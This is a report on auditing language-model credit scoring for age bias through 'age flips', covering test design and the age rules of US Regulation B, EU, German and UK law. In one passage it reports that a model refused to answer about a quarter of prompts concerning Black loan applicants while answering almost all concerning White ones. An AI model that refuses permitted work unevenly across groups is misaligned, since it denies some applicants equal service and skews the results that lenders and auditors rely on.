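Up to 3% of decisions might depend on age with 100 pairs, and up to 0.2% with 1,500. For an average shift, the tester should decide beforehand how large a shift would be acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The interval for Gemma's approval gap would fall within a tolerance of one percentage point but not half a point.

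The tester should check every output the lender uses. Three of the eight models in Bowen and colleagues' race test showed no detectable gap in approvals, and one of them approved every application. All three still recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 0.07 to 0.24 points. The tester should also check for missing answers. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after repeated attempts.

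A score that stays the same in one test may change with other wordings or ages. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on insurance claims and found that the usual audit, which compares only men with women and uses a single prompt setup, led to misleading conclusions about gender bias. An age test should cover the different ways the lender's model receives an applicant's age, such as a birth date or a number of years.

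An age flip cannot detect proxies when the application omits age, so the lender also has to compare approvals, prices and repayment across real age groups. It can store applicants' ages separately, without showing them to the model. A gap between the groups does not prove bias, as the earlier example of two lenders showed, but the lender can use it to decide where to look for an excessive penalty, such as one for having been in a job only a short time.

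The lender should repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes, and at regular intervals even if neither seems to have changed. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their main race experiment after three months, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.44 percentage points. The increase in the approval gap was more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be sampling error.

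## When the law lets a lender count age

The same shift in a credit score can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. In the United States, whether it is lawful can also depend on how the lender built the scoring system and whether the applicant has turned 62.

### The American rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) lists the prohibited grounds, which include race, sex, marital status and age. The ban on age discrimination protects anyone old enough to make a binding contract, so it covers a 24-year-old as well as a 68-year-old.

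The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules on age in Regulation B, under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. This section, whose current version took effect on 21 July 2026, generally bans lenders from considering an applicant's age but makes exceptions that depend on the kind of system the lender uses.

A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment. To qualify under section 1002.2(p), the system must meet four conditions:

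- It rests on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

Such a system may give a 24-year-old fewer points than a 40-year-old, but it may not attach a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines "elderly" as 62 or older. The Act itself contains the same limit, so the CFPB can't remove it by rewriting the regulation.

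Any other way of evaluating applicants is a *judgmental system*, even if a computer does the evaluating. A lender using one can't base its decision or its terms on age. It may consider age only to work out some other "pertinent element of creditworthiness", and must do so case by case. For example, it may ask how long an applicant has until retirement, to judge whether their income, including any pension, will support the loan to the end. It may also use age to interpret a short time in a job, because a young applicant may have only just started work.

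Under either kind of system, a lender may favour applicants aged 62 or over.

### Which kind of system is a language model?

A zero-shot language model is almost certainly a judgmental system under these rules. It fails the first condition because it learned from general text rather than from a comparison of borrowers who repaid and borrowers who didn't. Good predictions don't change that, because the regulation also sets requirements for how developers build the system.

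According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for compliance staff, the regulation has only two categories of system, so a language model that fails the statistical test is "judgmental" even if it puts every applicant through the same prompt. A lender may still automate its decisions with such a system, and the failure matters only if the system considers age. A lender also can't argue that language models are too new for the rules to cover, because the official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the rules to every method of evaluating credit. But Regulation B doesn't mention language models, so this is an interpretation that a court could reject.

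A model fine-tuned on the lender's own recent loans is more likely to qualify, provided the lender validates it and keeps revalidating it. A model that is instead given past loans in its prompt is less likely to qualify, especially if its probabilities are as inaccurate as GPT-4o's were in Lavecchia and colleagues' test. A lender may buy a system from another company but must validate it on its own loans once it has enough of them.

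Many lenders would probably combine a language model with a conventional scorecard. Regulation B allows this, but lets the lender score age directly only in the statistically sound part. In the judgmental part, the lender may use age only to interpret something else about the applicant. A lender whose scorecard lawfully uses age therefore can't simply give the same age to a zero-shot model too. A tester can check the language model separately by changing the age in its prompt but not in the scorecard's input.

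### Changing 24 to 40

Suppose an applicant scores 70 at age 24 and 76 at age 40, where a higher score means lower risk. Regulation B allows this difference if the scoring system is statistically sound. The comparison with repayment data described earlier would help the lender justify including the age effect in the model.

In a zero-shot model, the same six-point shift is a problem because only age has changed. Even a shift too small to affect any decision is evidence that the lender takes age into account, which the general ban forbids. A supervisor might object even if the applicant got the same loan at the same price and suffered no obvious loss.

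The lender could reply that the model used age only to interpret another entry, such as the applicant's three years in her job. But three years is a long time in one job for a 24-year-old and unremarkable for a 40-year-old, so this use of age should help the younger applicant, the opposite of what the test found. The tester can also remove the job entry from both copies. If the six-point difference remains, the job entry doesn't explain it.

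To correct the penalty by offering better terms to everyone under 30, the lender would have to meet the rules for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve groups with particular needs. These rules apply to any programme that favours people below 62. The CFPB's 2026 amendments added conditions to such programmes when a for-profit lender selects people by age, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

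An age flip can also detect a difference that doesn't count as scoring age under the regulation. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. Changing an applicant's age from 24 to 40 switches the scorecard and may change the score a lot. But under the commentary, this system isn't considered to score age, because the second scorecard covers a wide range of ages, including the elderly.

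### Changing 50 to 68

Even if a lender's records prove that 68-year-olds default more often than 50-year-olds, the law does not let its scoring system count the older applicants' age against them.

The tester also has to compare the score at 68 with scores across the whole range of ages below 62, not just at 50. If a system gives points for age, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a model gives the same applicant 78 at age 40, 74 at 50 and 74 at 68. Changing the age from 50 to 68 doesn't change the score, but the 68-year-old scores four points below the 40-year-old, which the rule doesn't allow.

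Comparing a 68-year-old's score with the score at the most favoured younger age can exaggerate the effect of age. Suppose the tester tries nine younger ages, from 20 to 60 in steps of five, and each average score has an independent standard error of 0.2 points. Even if age had no effect, the highest of the nine averages would exceed the true value by about 0.3 points on average, so the 68-year-old would appear to be penalised. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the applicants to find the most favoured age and the other half to measure the gap.

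A scorecard that adds up points deducts the same number for age from every 68-year-old, whereas a language model might lower some of their scores and raise others. The regulation doesn't specify whether gains for some elderly applicants can offset losses for others. A cautious lender would look for any identifiable group of 68-year-olds who lose points, even if the signed shift is zero.

If the model is judgmental, the lender has to connect a lower score at 68 to something specific about the loan. Bowen and colleagues found a lower approval rate for 70-year-olds seeking 30-year mortgages, which is close to an example in the commentary. In that example, an elderly applicant who makes a 5% down payment might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage, but might with a larger down payment or a shorter loan. The lender may consider the applicant's age when the loan would outlast their life expectancy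 and the cost of recovering the money from the property could exceed their share of its value.

A tester can check this explanation by repeating the age change with a ten-year mortgage and a 40% down payment. If the penalty stays the same, the length of the loan and the risk to the collateral probably don't explain it. For the $10,000 unsecured loan in the opening example, the tester could state in both versions that the applicant has a guaranteed income of $50,000 a year for life. If the model still gives her a lower score at 68, the prospect of her salary ending isn't the only reason.

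A test of the total effect of age might also change the applicant's salary to a pension, which brings in a separate rule. A lender may consider how large a pension is and how likely it is to continue, but may not discount the income because it comes from a pension.

The table summarises how the rules apply to the two changes:

| Type of system | 24 compared with 40 | 50 compared with 68 |
|---|---|---|
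| Statistically sound | Either age may score lower if the data support it | The 68-year-old's age must count at least as favourably as any age under 62 |
| Judgmental | Age may only help to interpret another part of the application | The same, except that the lender may favour the 68-year-old |

Most published tests don't fit these rules well. They split applicants at age 25 or leave "old" undefined, so they don't isolate the applicants aged 62 or over whom the stricter rule protects.

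### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that doesn't mention the attribute but disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require the lender to have intended harm.

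An age flip can provide evidence of disparate treatment because it changes the protected attribute itself. It can't reveal disparate impact, such as how a rule that penalizes short job tenure affects younger applicants. A disparate-impact claim would depend on the difference in outcomes between real age groups and on whether the lender had a good enough reason for the rule.

For decades, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC removes disparate impact from bank examinations*, 2025).

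The CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B in November 2025. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, but the bureau adopted the rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never before held that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and kept the exceptions for age.

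Under the new wording, a neutral criterion breaks the rules only if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that attribute. Length of employment would be unlikely to meet that standard in an ordinary scorecard, but it might if a lender chose it to keep out young people. The case is harder if a lender discovers by testing that the criterion disadvantages young people and keeps it because it predicts repayment. A claimant could use the lender's knowledge as evidence of intent, although knowing about a disadvantage isn't the same as intending it.

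Two lawsuits are challenging the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. They argue that the Act permits disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no power to eliminate them. The CFPB maintains that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) suggests the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact liability.

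The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second lawsuit in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the amended regulation while it considers the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. As of early December 2026, lenders have to follow the amended regulation.

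Other laws only partly fill the gap. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but doesn't list age among its protected attributes. States can also set their own rules, as Illinois does for scoring systems that use age in the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Empirically Derived Credit Systems*, so complying with Regulation B may not be enough in every state.

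### What American bank examiners look for

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, its first guidance for examiners on banks' use of AI. Despite its title, the document covers ordinary banking uses, including credit decisions. It uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence.

The OCC (2026) framework is more relevant to language models than to conventional scorecards, which fall under separate guidance on model risk. It encourages examiners to focus on what could go wrong and how much the bank has delegated to the system, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a zero-shot model that rejects applicants automatically should get more scrutiny than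 one that summarises their files for a loan officer.

Banks don't have to follow the OCC's framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it is a resource for examiners and creates no enforceable standards. It may still affect what banks do. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks usually comply closely with this kind of guidance.

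Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. As reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it objects that:

- the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending
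- it omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks
- it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The news report includes no reply from the OCC, but the framework's contents allow a partial check. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the framework does discuss boards and senior managers. But it describes what they "may" do, such as naming the executives accountable for AI, which is weaker than making them responsible. The charge of inconsistency also has some basis, because the framework doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet its governance section suggests that their boards may establish one.

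The framework acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and a breach harder to detect. It also states that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Banks must already give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. Better Markets is asking for more, including independent audits of lending models. An age flip could form part of such an audit. The explanation given to one applicant can't replace that test, because a bank could cite "insufficient savings" to both a 24-year-old and a 50-year-old while its model required far more of the 50-year-old.

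### The European Union and Germany

The European Union regulates the scoring system and the lending decision through different laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except when it is used to detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

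The Act doesn't ban the use of age or set a maximum acceptable shift. Its 2024 text requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the data used to train, validate and test the system for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty can fall on a bank even if another company made the language model. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to score borrowers can become the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the model's intended purpose.

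Article 6 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive prohibits discrimination in the conditions for getting credit on any ground, including age, listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The directive doesn't cover mortgages. Member states must apply their national versions of it from 20 November 2026.

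Unlike the American rules, Article 6 has no special protection for applicants aged 62 or over and no separate category for statistically sound systems. Changing an applicant's age from 24 to 40 therefore raises the same question as changing it from 50 to 68, which is whether the lender has an objective justification for any difference in score. Repayment data would be the obvious source for one, and a zero-shot model's general associations with young or old people would be a poor substitute.

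Under German law, the type of contract also matters. Section 19 of the General Equal Treatment Act, as it stood in 2025, prohibits age discrimination in "bulk business", meaning contracts that companies typically make with many customers on similar terms without regard to who they are. It also covers contracts where the customer's identity matters only a little. A supermarket purchase clearly qualifies, but whether loans do is disputed, because a lender normally cares a great deal about the borrower's finances. A small online loan with standard terms is more plausibly bulk business than an individually negotiated mortgage.

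If the prohibition applies, section 20 allows a lender to treat applicants differently by age when it has an objective reason. The Act sets a stricter test for insurers, who must base such treatment on recognised principles of calculating risk. Lenders don't have to meet that test, but a lender that could meet it would be in a strong position. German law also recognises indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so deleting age from an application doesn't settle the matter as easily as it now might under Regulation B.

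### The United Kingdom

Great Britain gives lenders the most freedom. The Equality Act 2010 generally prohibits age discrimination in services, but paragraph 20A of Schedule 3, as it stood in 2025, exempts financial services, including credit. A lender that considers age when assessing risk is exempt only if the information it uses is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

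A lender with good repayment data could therefore score a 24-year-old below a 40-year-old, or a 68-year-old below a 50-year-old. An American scoring system could not lawfully score the 68-year-old lower because of age, even with the same data.

A zero-shot model makes the condition about sources much harder to meet. The lender would have to explain what information about age and risk the model relied on, and no one could check an answer like "something in its training text." The lender might try to meet the condition by comparing the model's age effect with its own loan records, but any part of the effect that the records don't support would be hard to defend.

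### Using an age flip as evidence

An applicant who suspects age discrimination usually can't run the test. Sending an American bank a second application with a false age could be a crime, and the applicant can't see the prompt. In a lawsuit, the applicant could ask the court to order the lender to disclose its model version, prompt and cut-off. An expert could then score the original application at several ages. The applicant would also need to show that the lender used that system and that the difference in scores led to a refusal or worse terms.

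European applicants may have another way to learn how age affected their credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under data-protection law, a national court could accept an explanation of an automated credit assessment as sufficiently clear if it showed how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. An age flip provides this information for age. It would describe only that person's case, however, and the applicant would still need to know whether the lender had an objective reason for the difference.

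This kind of evidence is more valuable in Germany and Britain because of their rules on the burden of proof. If a German claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that it didn't break the law, and British courts follow a similar rule. A believable pair with a shift much larger than the placebo's could help move the burden to the lender. In Britain, however, the lender can then rely on the financial-services exemption if its information about age meets the conditions.

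The evidence a lender needs depends on its defence. In the United States, a lender that relies on the statistical exception needs records of how it built, validated and revalidated the system, and a comparison of scores for applicants over 62 with scores at every younger age. A lender with a judgmental system needs to show which part of the application it used age to interpret. Further tests that change that part can support or undermine its explanation. In Europe, the lender needs evidence that the size of the score difference matches the difference in risk, ideally from its own borrowers.

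Some American lenders may worry that testing creates evidence against them. Regulation B protects the results of certain voluntary self-tests from disclosure, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that produce information unavailable from loan files. Rescoring an application with a different age arguably does, since no file contains the score the applicant would have received at another age. Comparing approval rates across real age groups probably wouldn't qualify, because it uses existing records. A lender should get legal advice before relying on the protection.

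A supervisor can ask for more than either side in a single dispute can, such as requiring the lender to run the age flip through its complete system and, where the law covers indirect discrimination, to compare real age groups. In the United States, an OCC examiner no longer looks for disparate impact but could still use an age flip to check for disparate treatment. The examiner would first have to determine whether the model is statistically sound or judgmental, because a six-point advantage for a 40-year-old over a 24-year-old may be lawful in one kind of model but not the other.
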